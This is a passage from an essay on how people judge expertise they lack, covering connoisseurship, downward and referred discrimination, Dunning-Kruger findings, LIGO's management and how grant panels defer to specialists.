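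Social judgment was probably not the only cause of the delay. ScienceAlert quotes Latała and Matlak, who called the proof beautiful but found the original paper "not too easy to follow". Still, reputation seems to have mattered. Grigori Perelman also bypassed the journals when he posted on arXiv the missing steps in a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. He was already highly respected, and Collins and colleagues observe that this posting was enough to make mathematicians examine his work.

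Insiders can also shut out a whole subject. For long periods, physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory, or how to interpret it, respectable physics. Collins and colleagues say that physics journals discounted or wrongly dismissed David Bohm and others who worked on the subject. The historian David Kaiser argues that work from this near-fringe later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography.

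arXiv has built some of this judgment into its procedures. According to Reyes-Galindo's *Automating the Horae* (2016), its founder Paul Ginsparg admitted that the system immediately flags papers on topics that physicists abandoned long ago. He denied blacklisting particular authors, an accusation that the Nobel prizewinner Brian Josephson has made. Nautilus reports that credible ideas do sometimes end up on the wrong side of arXiv's filters and moderators.

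It therefore matters to an outsider whether specialists have rejected a claim or have only grown tired of the people who make it. Clapham's respondents had not studied his argument, but they believed many experiments had already contradicted its basis. By contrast, nobody had shown that the Gaussian correlation inequality was false. Experts had seen too many bad proofs of it, which gave them a fair reason not to read another but was only weak evidence that the next one was wrong.

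How much work a claim takes to check also matters. Any graduate student in statistics could follow Royen's proof, so an outsider with something at stake could have asked one specialist to read it. Clapham's claim would have taken far more work to test, so an outsider has little choice but to follow the specialists for the time being. An outsider asking about Royen's proof in 2015 would have done better to find out which experts had read it carefully than to count opinions. The count would have been misleading, because most of the experts who doubted the proof had probably not read it carefully.

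## Technical connoisseurship and downward discrimination

A householder can judge a tiler by looking at a bathroom the tiler has finished, without knowing the tiler's reputation or how to lay a tile. Judgments like this rest on the work itself, so they come closer to what specialists do when they examine a proof or an experiment.

Collins and Evans define technical connoisseurship as the ability to judge skilled work that one cannot do, based on long familiarity with its products. They distinguish it from downward discrimination, the ability to judge people who know less than oneself by spotting their errors.

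### Judging the product

Collins and Evans's own example is a householder or an architect who can tell whether kitchen or bathroom tiles are laid properly. According to the reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, the book describes this ability as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". People who have looked at enough bathrooms know that the joints should run straight and that no tile should stick out beyond its neighbour.

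An architect is likely to be better at judging tiling than a householder, who may pay for two bathrooms in a lifetime. The architect has seen hundreds and can compare a new one with them. Much of what makes tiling good or bad is also visible on the surface. And when tiles crack or fall off after a winter, the architect hears about it and learns what to look for next time.

Neither of them can judge the work behind the tiles. If the tiler has left out the waterproof layer behind a shower, the wall still looks fine when the householder pays. The damp may take years to come through, and by then the householder may blame the plumbing. Seeing many finished bathrooms teaches people little about faults like this.

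The Cumbrian hill farmers had the same limit. They knew their sheep well, but they needed instruments to tell how much caesium was in the meat.

In 2016 Collins and colleagues extended connoisseurship to the users of cars and computers. They drew on the sociology of technology, which holds that the people who use a product, and even those who don't, help shape its design. The technical phase of a decision about cars can therefore include a large part of the public, whereas only a few people qualify to take part in that phase of an esoteric dispute.

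They call connoisseurship a hybrid, because consumers' preferences are part of the technology. This complicates the extension. People who use a car have a strong claim to say what cars should be like, but a much weaker one to say whether a particular car is safe. If drivers find a seat uncomfortable, they cannot be wrong about that, and the manufacturer ought to listen. But they may be mistaken in thinking their brakes are sound, and they are no better placed to judge than the householder looking at the shower wall.

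### Critics who do not practise

Sports fans are perhaps the most familiar connoisseurs. Equality by Lot's *The Dunning–Kruger effect and its implications for voting* (2015) reproduces a passage in which the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning distinguish sport from the subjects they had tested. They point out that knowing the rules of grammar or logic largely is the skill, so people who lack it can neither perform well nor recognise a good performance. Basketball also takes physical ability, so plenty of people have an impressive understanding of its strategies and techniques but could never dunk a ball.

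So critics who do not practise can judge well when they lack physical ability but not understanding. Basketball is also easy for them to judge because a fan can watch hundreds of games, the players do nearly everything in plain view, and the final score soon shows who was better.

Wine is a harder case. The philosopher David Hume retold a story from Cervantes about two men who tasted wine from a barrel. One noticed a trace of leather and the other of iron. People laughed at them both until someone emptied the barrel and found a key on a leather thong. Hume took the key as proof of their taste. WGBH's *Is Wine Tasting Junk Science* (2014) argues instead that the proof lay in their ability to name what they noticed and so teach others to notice it, a point it credits to the philosopher Stanley Cavell.

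That seems a fair account of what a wine critic does for drinkers. It does not work for tiling, because a critic could teach a whole town to admire a feature of the joints that has nothing to do with keeping water out. The key in the barrel matters for technical questions because it would have been there whatever anyone tasted.

Connoisseurs of paintings often have no such check. *Connoisseurs* (Landin, 2026) describes the 1929 court case Hahn v Duveen. The art dealer Joseph Duveen had dismissed a painting as a copy without seeing it, while its owner was trying to sell it as a Leonardo. In cross-examination, a lawyer asked him whether scholars used inventories and documents to decide who had painted a picture. "No. Certainly not," he replied. The jurors were baffled by the nature of his skill and refused to reach a verdict. Their caution was reasonable, because a wrong attribution causes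 no visible failure such as a leak or a crack, and Duveen had just rejected the kind of evidence that might have exposed one.

### Products and producers

The reading notes also report that connoisseurship "turns on interactional expertise alone". This is puzzling because Collins says interactional expertise takes long immersion in specialists' talk, and a householder need not have spent any time with tilers.

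The 2016 paper fits the example better. It lists the contributions that require interactional expertise in one table and puts connoisseurship in another, among abilities that rest on expertise about a field rather than in it. But Collins and colleagues say that connoisseurs have some understanding of the field, unlike people who judge only by whom they trust.

Unlike the householder, someone who had spent years talking with tilers could discuss how the work is done, such as why a certain adhesive fails on a damp wall or which shortcuts tilers take when they are behind schedule. But someone who had only talked with tilers might be slow to see that a floor was uneven. Connoisseurs learn from products, and interactional experts learn from the people who make them. An architect who spends time on building sites probably has some of both kinds of expertise.

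### Why downward discrimination runs one way

Collins and colleagues illustrate downward discrimination with a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them. A listener needs to know very little science to see the mistake. Markers are laboratory tools for tracing material, and the plants that farmers later grow do not contain them. A listener who knows this can tell that they understand the subject better than the protester does, even if they could not describe how anyone modifies a plant.

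In their view, participants in a technical debate use this ability to decide that a claim is not worth investigating, even when it lies outside their own specialty. It lets them set the minimum a person must know to be worth hearing.

The reading notes describe judgments based on a field's substance as "down-directional" and purely social judgments as "omni-directional". Residents near Sellafield could distrust a professor of radiochemistry because the plant had concealed things before. They would have needed to know the chemistry to catch the professor in a technical mistake.

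Suppose a test has 100 problems, ordered from easiest to hardest. The judge can solve and check the easiest 60 but not the rest. Three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cara, answer every question. Ann gets only the easiest 50 right, Ben the easiest 80 and Cara the easiest 95.

The judge marks the first 60 problems. Ann gets ten wrong and Ben and Cara get none wrong, so the judge correctly ranks Ann below them. Beyond problem 60, the judge can see only where the answers differ. Ben and Cara disagree on problems 81 to 95, so at least one of them is wrong on each, but the judge cannot tell which. Reviewers often face this difficulty when judging specialists stronger than themselves, as do people who rate an AI system's answers to questions they could not answer themselves.

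The judge can therefore set a floor anywhere up to 60 but cannot rank the people above 60. Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* describes a computer simulation of an election in which the German sociologist Mato Nagel gave voters a similar limit. Their leadership skills followed a bell curve, and he assumed that no voter could recognise a candidate as more skilled than themselves. The winner was always someone a little above average. Nagel concluded that voters rarely if ever choose the ablest leaders, though they do keep out poor ones. Because the simulation assumes this limit, it is not evidence that real voters have it.

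The example also assumes that difficulty is the same for everyone. In real fields, one person finds statistics easy and another anatomy, so judges with different strengths can check more together than any one could alone, while adding judges who all know the same 60 answers does not increase the number the group can check.

### When checking is easier than finding

So far, the judge has been able to check only answers to problems they could have solved themselves. This limit nearly holds in grammar, where people need the same rule to write a correct sentence and to recognise one. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that in most domains, monitoring one's own performance takes much the same knowledge as performing well.

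Arithmetic has clear exceptions. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. Dividing by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) first succeeds at the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. With much larger numbers, the search can become hopeless while the check remains easy.

Formal proofs are another exception. Every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a patient reader or a computer program can check each step without being able to find the proof. Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality was also far easier to follow than to find, though he did not write it in this strict form.

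Medicine falls in between. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm a colleague's diagnosis of it by ordering a test, if a reliable one exists.

Suppose the judge can still solve only 60 of the 100 problems but can check answers up to number 90. The judge now finds 50 right answers from Ann, 80 from Ben and 90 from Cara, and so ranks all three correctly. But Cara's real score is 95, and the judge couldn't tell her apart from a fourth candidate who solved all 100. Easier checking raises the judge's limit, but removes it only when the judge can check every problem.

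Some checks give the judge only part of what they want to know. Confirming a proof does not show that the theorem is interesting, or that it is the one somebody needed. A driver can measure a proposed route without learning whether a shorter one exists. But measuring the routes may be enough to compare two experts, since the driver can see which of them found the shorter one.

### Experiments on judging other people's skill

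In one of the four studies in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave participants a grammar test. Several weeks later they invited back those who had scored in the top and bottom quarters and gave each of them five other participants' tests to grade. The top scorers graded much more accurately.

The researchers then asked the graders to judge themselves again. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) gives their estimates as percentiles, the percentage of people they believed they had beaten. After seeing the other tests, top scorers raised the estimate of their own result from about 70 to 80, which was closer to the truth. Bottom scorers went from about 61 to 65, a change small enough to be due to chance, and still did not notice that their own tests were among the worst. Dunning reports the same pattern among medical students who watched videos of their peers interviewing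 patients. Top performers' self-ratings moved closer to their supervisors' opinion of them, while the weakest performers' self-ratings did not change.

In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning describes a later experiment on how people judge someone better than themselves. His team tested people's logical reasoning, then showed them other students' completed tests, which ranged from very poor to perfect, and asked how many answers each student had got right. Nearly everyone recognised the student who had 4 right out of 20. On average, they thought the student with all 20 right had scored 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference.

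Part of this result was bound to happen, because nobody can overestimate a perfect score. People who were unsure and guessed near the middle would also have put the best student at about 12, but they would have put the worst student there too. People actually placed the worst student correctly.

Dunning's explanation is that people mistake a correct answer for an error when it differs from their own. This is worse than the difficulty in the made-up test, where the judge knew which problems were too hard for them. Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about problems 61 to 80, and Ann has the same misconceptions and gives the same wrong answers. The table compares this judge with the earlier two.

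| Candidate | Actual score | Judge who can check 60 problems and knows it | Judge who can check 90 | Judge who can check 60 and is confidently wrong about the next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Ben | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Cara | 95 | 60 | 90 | 60 |

The last judge ranks Ann first, and so cannot reliably identify even the people who fall below a minimum standard. So in practice, downward discrimination depends on judges knowing roughly the limits of their own knowledge.

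Groups can make the same mistake. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns organisations against relying on a crowd's average opinion when too few of its members can identify the best idea. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* (2024), summarising earlier research, describes groups that quickly spot their weakest members but suspect their best member of making mistakes.

Even people who clearly know more can misjudge those below them. *Adapting the McMaster-Ottawa scale and developing behavioral anchors for assessing performance* reports a 2014 exercise at the University of Southern California's medical school. Sixteen students acted out performances in a staged clinical encounter, five below the expected level, five at it and six above it. Fifteen members of the teaching staff then tried to identify the level of each performance. They were right in 146 of 240 judgments,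 or 61 per cent, compared with about a third expected from guessing. The best two staff members each placed 13 of the 16 students correctly, and the worst two each placed only 6.

The teachers had most trouble with the students who were meant to be weak, recognising them only 45 per cent of the time. One teacher missed all five. The students were acting and may not have performed badly enough, and some teachers may have been lenient. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that everybody can spot a poor performer. A lapse in teamwork is easier to miss or excuse than a wrong answer on a logic test, which is obvious to anyone who knows the right one.

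### Why weak judges don't notice

Judges miss faults they have never learned to look for, and they get no sign that they have missed any. Dunning describes a study in which first-year nursing students were filmed dressing a wound and then watched the video with an instructor. The students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92 per cent of the glove errors that their instructors noticed, but only 15 per cent of the swab errors.

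More advanced training does not remove the problem. In another study, Dunning and Deanna Caputo asked psychology graduate students from across the United States to criticise the methods of four studies with deliberately planted flaws. The students' ratings of their performance did not reflect how many flaws they had missed. When the researchers told them about the missed flaws, the students lowered their ratings of their own skill, except for the skills they used in their own research.

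People can be especially confident in a mistake they make consistently. In the Wason selection task, a standard logic puzzle, people see four cards marked A, B, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test a rule, usually that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but many turn over A and 4. Dunning reports that participants who got almost every puzzle wrong had often applied one mistaken method throughout, as systematically as the best participants applied the right one. Confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. If such people marked other people's answers, they would confidently reject the correct ones.

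The weakest participants in the 1999 paper needed to learn some of the skill before they could see that they lacked it. Those in the bottom quarter on these puzzles thought they had done better than 55 per cent of the others, when they had done better than only 12 per cent. Kruger and Dunning then gave about half of the participants a 20-minute lesson in solving the puzzles. Afterwards, the weakest of those taught rated their original performance 19 percentile points lower.

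Critics have argued that the pattern is largely a statistical artefact. A test score is partly luck, so the lowest scorers include some people who were unlucky, and their estimates of their own performance will look too high even if their self-knowledge is no worse than anyone else's. In an interview with Powell, *David Dunning* (2024), Dunning replied that he and others had tested this explanation, and that critics concentrate on the first two of the four studies in the 1999 paper. The study with the lesson on the puzzles is one that luck explains less well, because the participants' scores stayed the same and only their opinion of those scores changed.

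Other evidence suggests that people have some sense of their limits. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) found that the poorest performers were much less confident than the best ones, although still more confident than their scores warranted. This contradicts the popular idea that the least competent people are the most confident. A weak judge may well feel less sure than a strong one, but an employer or a patient usually hears only one judge at a time and so can't compare their confidence.

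## Referred expertise

Someone who can check only the easier answers on a test cannot rank the candidates who also got the harder ones right. Directors of large scientific projects often face this problem, because staff members know much more about their own specialties than any director could. The directors still have to choose between competing designs, and the staff have to respect the choice.

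Many of these directors trained in a different science. They bring what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, which is expertise gained in one field and applied to another. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* give the example of a physicist running a telescope project. By the book's definition, the expertise must be contributory in the original field and its use in the new one is "indirect", so the physicist must have done real physics but need not do any for the telescope.

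In 2007 Collins and Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager when it was built, examined how directors of technical projects manage, using interviews with two of them. Collins and Evans conclude from this work that interactional expertise in the field they move into is one of technical managers' main resources. Referred expertise also helps explain how they manage. Sanders himself went on to manage the Thirty Meter Telescope project from 2004 until the start of 2021, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*. Two interviews and a co-author who did the job himself are good evidence of how managers see their work, but they cannot show that managers without a scientific background would have done worse.

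### Particle physicists at LIGO

Barry Barish and Sanders came to gravitational waves from particle physics. They had been building a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American accelerator, when Congress cancelled the collider in 1993. The following year Barish became director of LIGO and brought Sanders in.

Barish describes one of his early technical decisions at LIGO in CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020). LIGO had planned to use a gas laser, but Barish thought solid-state lasers had a better future because the technology was advancing quickly and industry could already build them. The most promising ones produced invisible infrared light. Interferometer physicists were used to small benchtop set-ups with green light, which made the mirrors easy to align. Barish was used to working with invisible particle beams, so infrared light did not worry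 him.

His background in particle physics had taught him that people can work with a beam they cannot see, which removed one reason for preferring the gas laser, but it did not make him an expert on lasers. For that knowledge he turned to leading groups in Hannover, Adelaide and Stanford, which became the core of LIGO's laser group. He changed the existing specialists' plan by bringing in other specialists. This is his own account, given after he had won a Nobel Prize for the project, and the people who had planned the gas laser might tell it differently.

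Barish and Sanders also brought a way of organising research. In its slides, LIGO describes its collaboration as an outgrowth of high-energy physics, where large groups of scientists share a central accelerator and its detectors. Gravitational wave physicists also depend on a few expensive instruments, so the arrangement suited them. Sanders recalls in Caltech Archives' *Gary H. Sanders* (1998) that some members of the French and Italian project wanted to analyse their data in private and compete with LIGO. When he proposed at a January 1995 meeting that the groups work together, they argued about it, but the argument led to a plan to record their data in the same format so they could combine it later if they chose to.

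Experience in particle physics helped less with analysing the data. Experiments at CERN use triggers to select which events to record, whereas LIGO records continuously and has to search all its data. LIGO's scientists also have to compare the signals with predictions from general relativity, which Barish calls a more theoretical task than analysis in particle physics. He concentrated on the instrument, though he says he did so because its sensitivity was the limiting factor for LIGO.

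Before agreeing to lead the project, Barish insisted on reviewing its cost, schedule and technical design, and on being free to change them. The review took about half a year. Sanders says he and Barish concluded that LIGO would be easier to build than their Super Collider detector, even though it came closer to some physical limits. In 1998 Sanders expected all three interferometers to reach their planned sensitivity by the end of 2001, but he warned that noise was hard to predict. LIGO became operational in August 2002, so he was somewhat too optimistic.

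A director's power to overrule specialists is limited because they can leave. Sanders estimates that about twenty of LIGO's original thirty or forty members left. One was Bob Spero, whose worries about noise Collins later raised with Barish. Sanders says nobody asked them to go, and suggests that they were worn out by earlier conflicts, resented the newcomers and disliked working to a schedule. But Barish says his first difficult task was to make LIGO smaller by moving out people who would not contribute constructively. On either account, the project lost many of the people who knew its early instruments best and might have noticed a newcomer's mistakes. LIGO recovered, and detected gravitational waves more than twenty years after it was funded in 1994.

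### Knowledge of methods and knowledge of scientists

Barish's familiarity with invisible beams differs in kind from a manager's sense of when scientists are exaggerating, so in 2016 Collins and colleagues split referred expertise into two types.

Technical referred expertise is the use of technical knowledge from one field in another, and it requires at least interactional expertise in the new field. For example, Barish had to understand interferometers well enough to know what changing the laser would involve, or his experience with particle beams could have misled him.

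Referred discrimination means using what one has learned about scientists' behavior in one field to judge claims in another. Scientists who champion an approach often insist that rival ideas will not work and that their own is simple and ready to use. An experienced manager knows when to discount such claims and when to believe them. Collins and colleagues class this as a meta-expertise because it is knowledge of people and requires no technical understanding of the new field.

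Suppose a manager comes from a field where project champions usually took twice as long as they said, and two groups in a new field each promise a working laser in six months. The manager can plan for a year, which is probably wiser than believing either group. But doubling both estimates does not help the manager choose between the lasers, and it will be wrong if scientists in the new field estimate cautiously. Members of grant panels have the same difficulty choosing when every applicant sounds confident.

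Referred discrimination is most useful when one claim stands alone or when the manager knows something about the people making rival claims. To choose between two equally confident advocates, the manager needs technical knowledge or advice from someone who has it.

### Services and ordinary management

A field can also use the work of outsiders who don't understand the field. Collins and colleagues call such work a deliverable. A scientist might ask someone to solve a set of equations or compile a literature review. The scientist then does all the work of fitting the result into the research. In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) give the example of a contractor who installs a seismometer to a set specification. The contractor need not know about the nearby interferometer, or that physicists will use the readings to reject data contaminated by ground movement.

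The arrangement fails when the customer cannot specify the job in advance. The Cardiff researchers hired a software firm to write the program for their imitation games, expecting it to adapt the program as it learned what the research needed. But the firm would do only what they had specified at the start, and charged extra for changes. The researchers then hired their own programmer, who joined the team and could learn what the games were for. Collins and colleagues conclude that a group should absorb such expertise instead of buying it from outside.

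This is the customers' account, and the firm could fairly reply that it had kept to the contract. Following the researchers' advice also takes time, because someone who joins a team has to learn its language, and for a seismometer that effort would be wasted.

Learning can also go in the other direction. Before gravitational waves had been detected, some LIGO scientists spent time with astronomers to learn how they thought. Collins and colleagues call these people ambassadors. In December 2016 one member emailed colleagues that the astronomers would rather receive more alerts about possible signals than fewer. Astrophysicists who joined LIGO could also explain their old colleagues' views, but they are referred experts because they had learned astrophysics before they arrived.

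| Role | What the person brings | Who has to understand both fields |
|---|---|---|
| Technical referred expert | Methods from an earlier field | The person who moves |
| Manager using referred discrimination | Knowledge of how scientists behave | Nobody, if scientists behave alike in both |
| Ambassador | Fluency learned by visiting another field | The person who visits |
| Supplier of a deliverable | A specified service | The customer, as far as the job requires |

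General management skill, such as keeping accounts and drawing up schedules, needs even less knowledge of the field. Just before he joined LIGO, Sanders spent eight months leading an inquiry into Los Alamos's involvement in radiation experiments on people during the Second World War. His team of 25 included doctors, physiologists and ethicists. He says he knew nothing about biology, but he could organise the people who did.

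Barish thinks such skill is not enough to build a new scientific instrument. He had studied how engineers manage bridge construction, and says he could pass an exam in project management. But a finished bridge stays as it is, while a physics experiment usually doesn't do what its builders want at first, and they find better methods while still building it. At LIGO he used some formal controls to keep to cost and schedule, but left researchers room to change the design. He says the hardest part was persuading researchers who disliked any structure.

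Barish is describing knowledge of how experiments develop, in this case how much a plan should be allowed to change. This does not fit neatly into either half of the 2016 split, since it is neither a technical method nor a judgment about who is exaggerating. It may be the most useful thing an experienced builder of experiments brings to a new field, because the textbooks leave it out.

Some leadership researchers make the broader claim that ability in an organisation's core activity should help determine who leads it. Barish's account supports this for science. But the claim would be hard to test by comparing organisations led by specialists with those led by general managers, because successful organisations may find it easier to recruit eminent specialists. Asking both kinds of manager to predict which of several technical proposals will succeed, then checking their predictions against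 the results, would be more informative because it would measure their judgment of specialists directly.

### What the two fields must have in common

Particle physics and gravitational wave physics study very different things, but Barish's experience carried over because both fields build large instruments that take years to finish and use invisible beams. Technical referred expertise therefore requires the two fields to share the particular feature that the method depends on, even if their subjects differ.

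Expertise in a related field is also not sufficient for judging a claim well. Peter Duesberg, one of the scientists whose views influenced Thabo Mbeki, was known for his research on retroviruses that cause cancer in animals. HIV is also a retrovirus, so he seemed well qualified to judge it. He argued that it was harmless, partly because the retroviruses he knew did not usually kill the cells they infected. But people with untreated HIV gradually lose the immune cells that the virus attacks. He had applied a rule to HIV that held only for the viruses he knew best. Collins and Evans consider his knowledge out of date, which would mean that he also lacked the current fluency that technical referred expertise requires.

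A mistake like this may be more likely between neighbouring fields than distant ones. A particle physicist who joins LIGO knows there is a lot to learn, but an expert on one retrovirus may see no need to ask how another differs. Outsiders are also more likely to believe an expert from a neighbouring field, because the credentials look exactly right.

Referred discrimination depends on people in the old and new fields being alike. A manager can still judge when to discount a claim if scientists in the new field compete for money and credit in similar ways and are about as frank with their managers. Sanders found a difference of this kind when he moved from a national laboratory to a university. In his experience, particle physicists alternate between years of building and years of research. He told LIGO's scientists that construction was like a sandstorm that would pass, after which they could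 do great science with the instrument. He thinks they probably did not listen. They were used to following their curiosity and had not been through the cycle that made his promise believable.

Robbie Vogt's career shows that a physicist's success in one setting may not carry over to another. Vogt, who directed LIGO before Barish, was a highly regarded member of the committee that oversaw Los Alamos, and Sanders says he gave excellent advice there. But engineers at LIGO told Sanders that Vogt could not make decisions. The National Science Foundation, which funded the project, wanted more insight into it than Vogt would tolerate, and he lost the directorship in February 1994. Sanders thinks Vogt's management style would probably have succeeded in the 1950s or early 1960s, when funders asked fewer questions.

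Sanders helped replace Vogt's management, so he is not a neutral witness. Vogt's explanation was that nobody could deal with complex decisions while under attack, and Sanders partly accepts this. Advising is also easier than directing, since an adviser can point out a problem and leave someone else to decide what to do.

LIGO's methods have since spread to a third field, radio astronomy. According to LIGO's slides, it was the first very large project the National Science Foundation had funded, and the foundation encouraged the managers of ALMA, a large radio telescope, to follow LIGO's approach. ALMA's oversight committee included experienced managers from LIGO and NASA. Radio astronomers also build large shared instruments, so the similarity that mattered at LIGO was present again. But the slides are LIGO's own assessment, and they describe what ALMA borrowed without comparing ALMA with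 a telescope that was managed differently.

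## How peer reviewers and grant panels judge work outside their specialty

Scientists regularly judge work they could not have done themselves. A journal editor sends a submitted paper to two or three researchers, who advise on whether to publish it. Funding bodies ask outside reviewers to assess research proposals, bring together a panel to rank them, or do both. All of this is called peer review, although a reviewer's specialty seldom matches the author's exactly.

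Collins and Evans hold that peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise. Reviewers read, think of the questions a specialist would ask, and argue with other reviewers, which takes fluency in the field's language but no experiments. But their comments also change papers and help decide which experiments take place, so Collins and colleagues found reviewers hard to classify.

Michèle Lamont, a Harvard sociologist, studied funding panels for her book *How Professors Think* (2009). Collins suggested in a comment on the book that her panellists were using a form of interactional expertise. Lamont doubted this in *Response* (2010) because her panellists were scholars in the humanities and social sciences who wrote and did research for a living, and so had the skills they were judging. She warned that the concept would lose its power if people applied it to too many kinds of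 knowledge.

Lamont's objection works well for the general qualities of a proposal. A historian can tell whether a sociologist has asked a clear question and planned a way to answer it. But the historian may not know whether other sociologists have already answered it, and Lamont's own interviews show panellists depending on colleagues for that knowledge.

The Physics World reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* objected for a different reason. He thought a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass as a gravitational wave physicist. The physicist would have done physics and know about mathematics, instruments and data handling, whereas the sociologist would know only which issues the specialists thought important. He was describing referred expertise, an idea he complained the book had left undeveloped.

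In Collins's second test, only one of the two markers who were physicists from other fields could pick out the specialists. This is slight evidence about peer review, and the markers had only short written answers. A referee's general training probably helps more when there are data and calculations to check.

### What happens in a panel

Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, give the most detailed account of how panel members judge work they know little about. They studied 12 panels in five American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences, where most of the proposals crossed disciplines. They carried out 81 interviews, 66 with 49 panel members (some of whom served in both years of the study) and 15 with programme officers and panel chairs.

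The process they describe runs roughly as follows:

1. Each member reads the proposals alone and ranks them.
2. The panel meets, and the member whose own research is closest to a proposal says whether it is new and sound.
3. The other members usually accept that opinion, even if they had ranked the proposal differently.
4. Members judge a proposal by the standards of the applicant's discipline and avoid arguing about whose methods are better.
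5. Where nobody has special knowledge, or the question is how interesting a topic is, members rely more on their own tastes.

One historian liked several proposals about Russia until a colleague who specialised in the subject told the panel that eleven books in Russian had already covered the same topics. The historian could not check this, but she deferred to her colleague because she respected her and knew her to be careful. An anthropologist who felt unable to tell a good philosophy proposal from a bad one always deferred to members with some knowledge of philosophy.

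Deference of this kind uses a social judgment about a colleague to answer a technical question. Panellists seldom discuss it openly, because questioning a colleague's expertise breaks the rules. Lamont and colleagues found that such breaches were the most common cause of conflict. Panellists may therefore leave a specialist's mistaken opinion unchallenged.

Sometimes even the closest specialist doesn't know the material well enough to check the work. An English professor remembered applying for a fellowship to study a set of government records that she knew better than anyone else. Reviewers could judge whether she was using Michel Foucault's theories properly, since many scholars know them, but it worried her that nobody could have told her if she had misread the records.

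Lamont and colleagues do not use Collins and Evans's categories, but most of what their panellists did fits one of them.

| What the panellist does | Kind of judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Says whether a proposal adds to a literature they know | Interactional or contributory expertise | The specialist who knew the Russian books |
| Accepts a colleague's verdict because of how the colleague works | Local discrimination | The historian who gave way to her |
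| Spots an applicant using a theory without understanding it | Downward discrimination | An English professor who disliked proposals that threw fashionable names together |
| Judges the design of a study in a neighbouring field | Technical referred expertise | A political scientist assessing a sociologist's plan |
| Favours a topic close to their own life | None, since this is taste | A lover of modern dance who liked a proposal on dance |

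The fourth example is hypothetical. It also shows where Lamont and Collins disagree. Collins's technical referred expertise requires some fluency in the new field, while Lamont thinks a scholar's general skills may be enough.

The interviews show only how panellists remembered and explained their decisions, usually within a few weeks. All the panellists thought the outcome had been fair, but Lamont says she treats these accounts as social facts and remains agnostic about whether peer review as a whole is fair. Panellists can also agree on a decision without sharing a standard. HuffPost's *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*, an extract from her book, stresses how little disciplines agree about what excellence means.

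### Hard on their own field

Most of the panellists whom Lamont and colleagues interviewed believed that members were hardest on proposals from their own field. An English professor gave high marks to exciting proposals in fields she knew nothing about, then heard a specialist say that the work was unoriginal. One panel chair said that the more Middle East specialists he had on his panel, the fewer Middle East proposals got through.

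Panellists also had a reason to appear strict. Members who kept promoting their own field, as one did with the Middle Ages, lost influence over other decisions. One member calculated from his own scores that he marked anthropology and history lower than the other social sciences, and told the panel so at the start.

Panellists from some disciplines found it easier than others to be strict with their own field. A historian said that he could be strict with history because history always did well. Philosophy won few awards, and other panellists described two philosophers as very eager to see their discipline on the list. In an interview quoted in the blog post *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (2009), Lamont said that philosophers do not believe people outside philosophy are qualified to evaluate their work. A panel that accepts this has to rely on the philosopher's judgment, even when other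 panellists think the philosopher is eager for philosophy to win.

### Schools of thought

Collins studied how committees award grants before he had a theory of expertise. *New Light on Old Boys* (1991), which he wrote with G. D. L. Travis, draws on observations of committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. Critics of peer review mostly complained about cronyism, in which well-connected scientists gave money to their friends. Travis and Collins thought cronyism would have little effect on the direction of science, because a committee that favours a few universities changes who gets the money but may still fund the same kinds of research.

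They were more concerned about what they called cognitive particularism, in which reviewers favour proposals from their own school of thought. This can happen even when the reviewer and applicant aren't friends, and it affects the direction of science because an approach with no supporters on the committee gets no money. In Collins's later terms, this is domain-specific discrimination. Scientists judge which colleagues are serious partly by which approaches they consider serious, so the judgment that helps specialists ignore bad work can also lead them to ignore a rival approach.

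Proposals that combine several fields are especially vulnerable to rejection because they may have no natural supporters. Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2016) discusses five years of data from the Australian Research Council's Discovery programme, in which interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. The result held after the researchers allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. Funding rates alone cannot show whether reviewers treat such proposals unfairly or the proposals are worse. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* (2016), Gabriele Bammer suspects that inadequate review is part of the cause, since reviewers trained in one discipline may be unable to judge how a project plans to bring several together.

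Kristin Oxley, of the Research Council of Norway, has since studied panels on a much larger scale, observing 75 panels and interviewing 82 panellists over three years in eight competitions run by five Nordic and European funders. In *Partial and particularistic*, Oxley (2025) found that individual members assessed only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and tended towards cognitive particularism, and that panel discussion could reinforce both habits.

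Oxley's conference paper *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review* (2025) describes a similar effect on risky proposals. Panellists paid more attention to faults than to promise, and discussion made them more cautious. Funders made this worse when their instructions equated a top score with the absence of faults. Low success rates also made it worse, because panellists then saw their task as finding reasons to reject. This misapplies downward discrimination, because an ambitious proposal usually offers more to object to.

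Panel discussion also has benefits. Oxley's *Meetings that matter* (2025) reports that panellists who expected to defend their opinions to colleagues reviewed proposals more systematically beforehand because their reputations were at stake. Reviewers who only send in scores do not face that pressure.

### Teaching the reviewers

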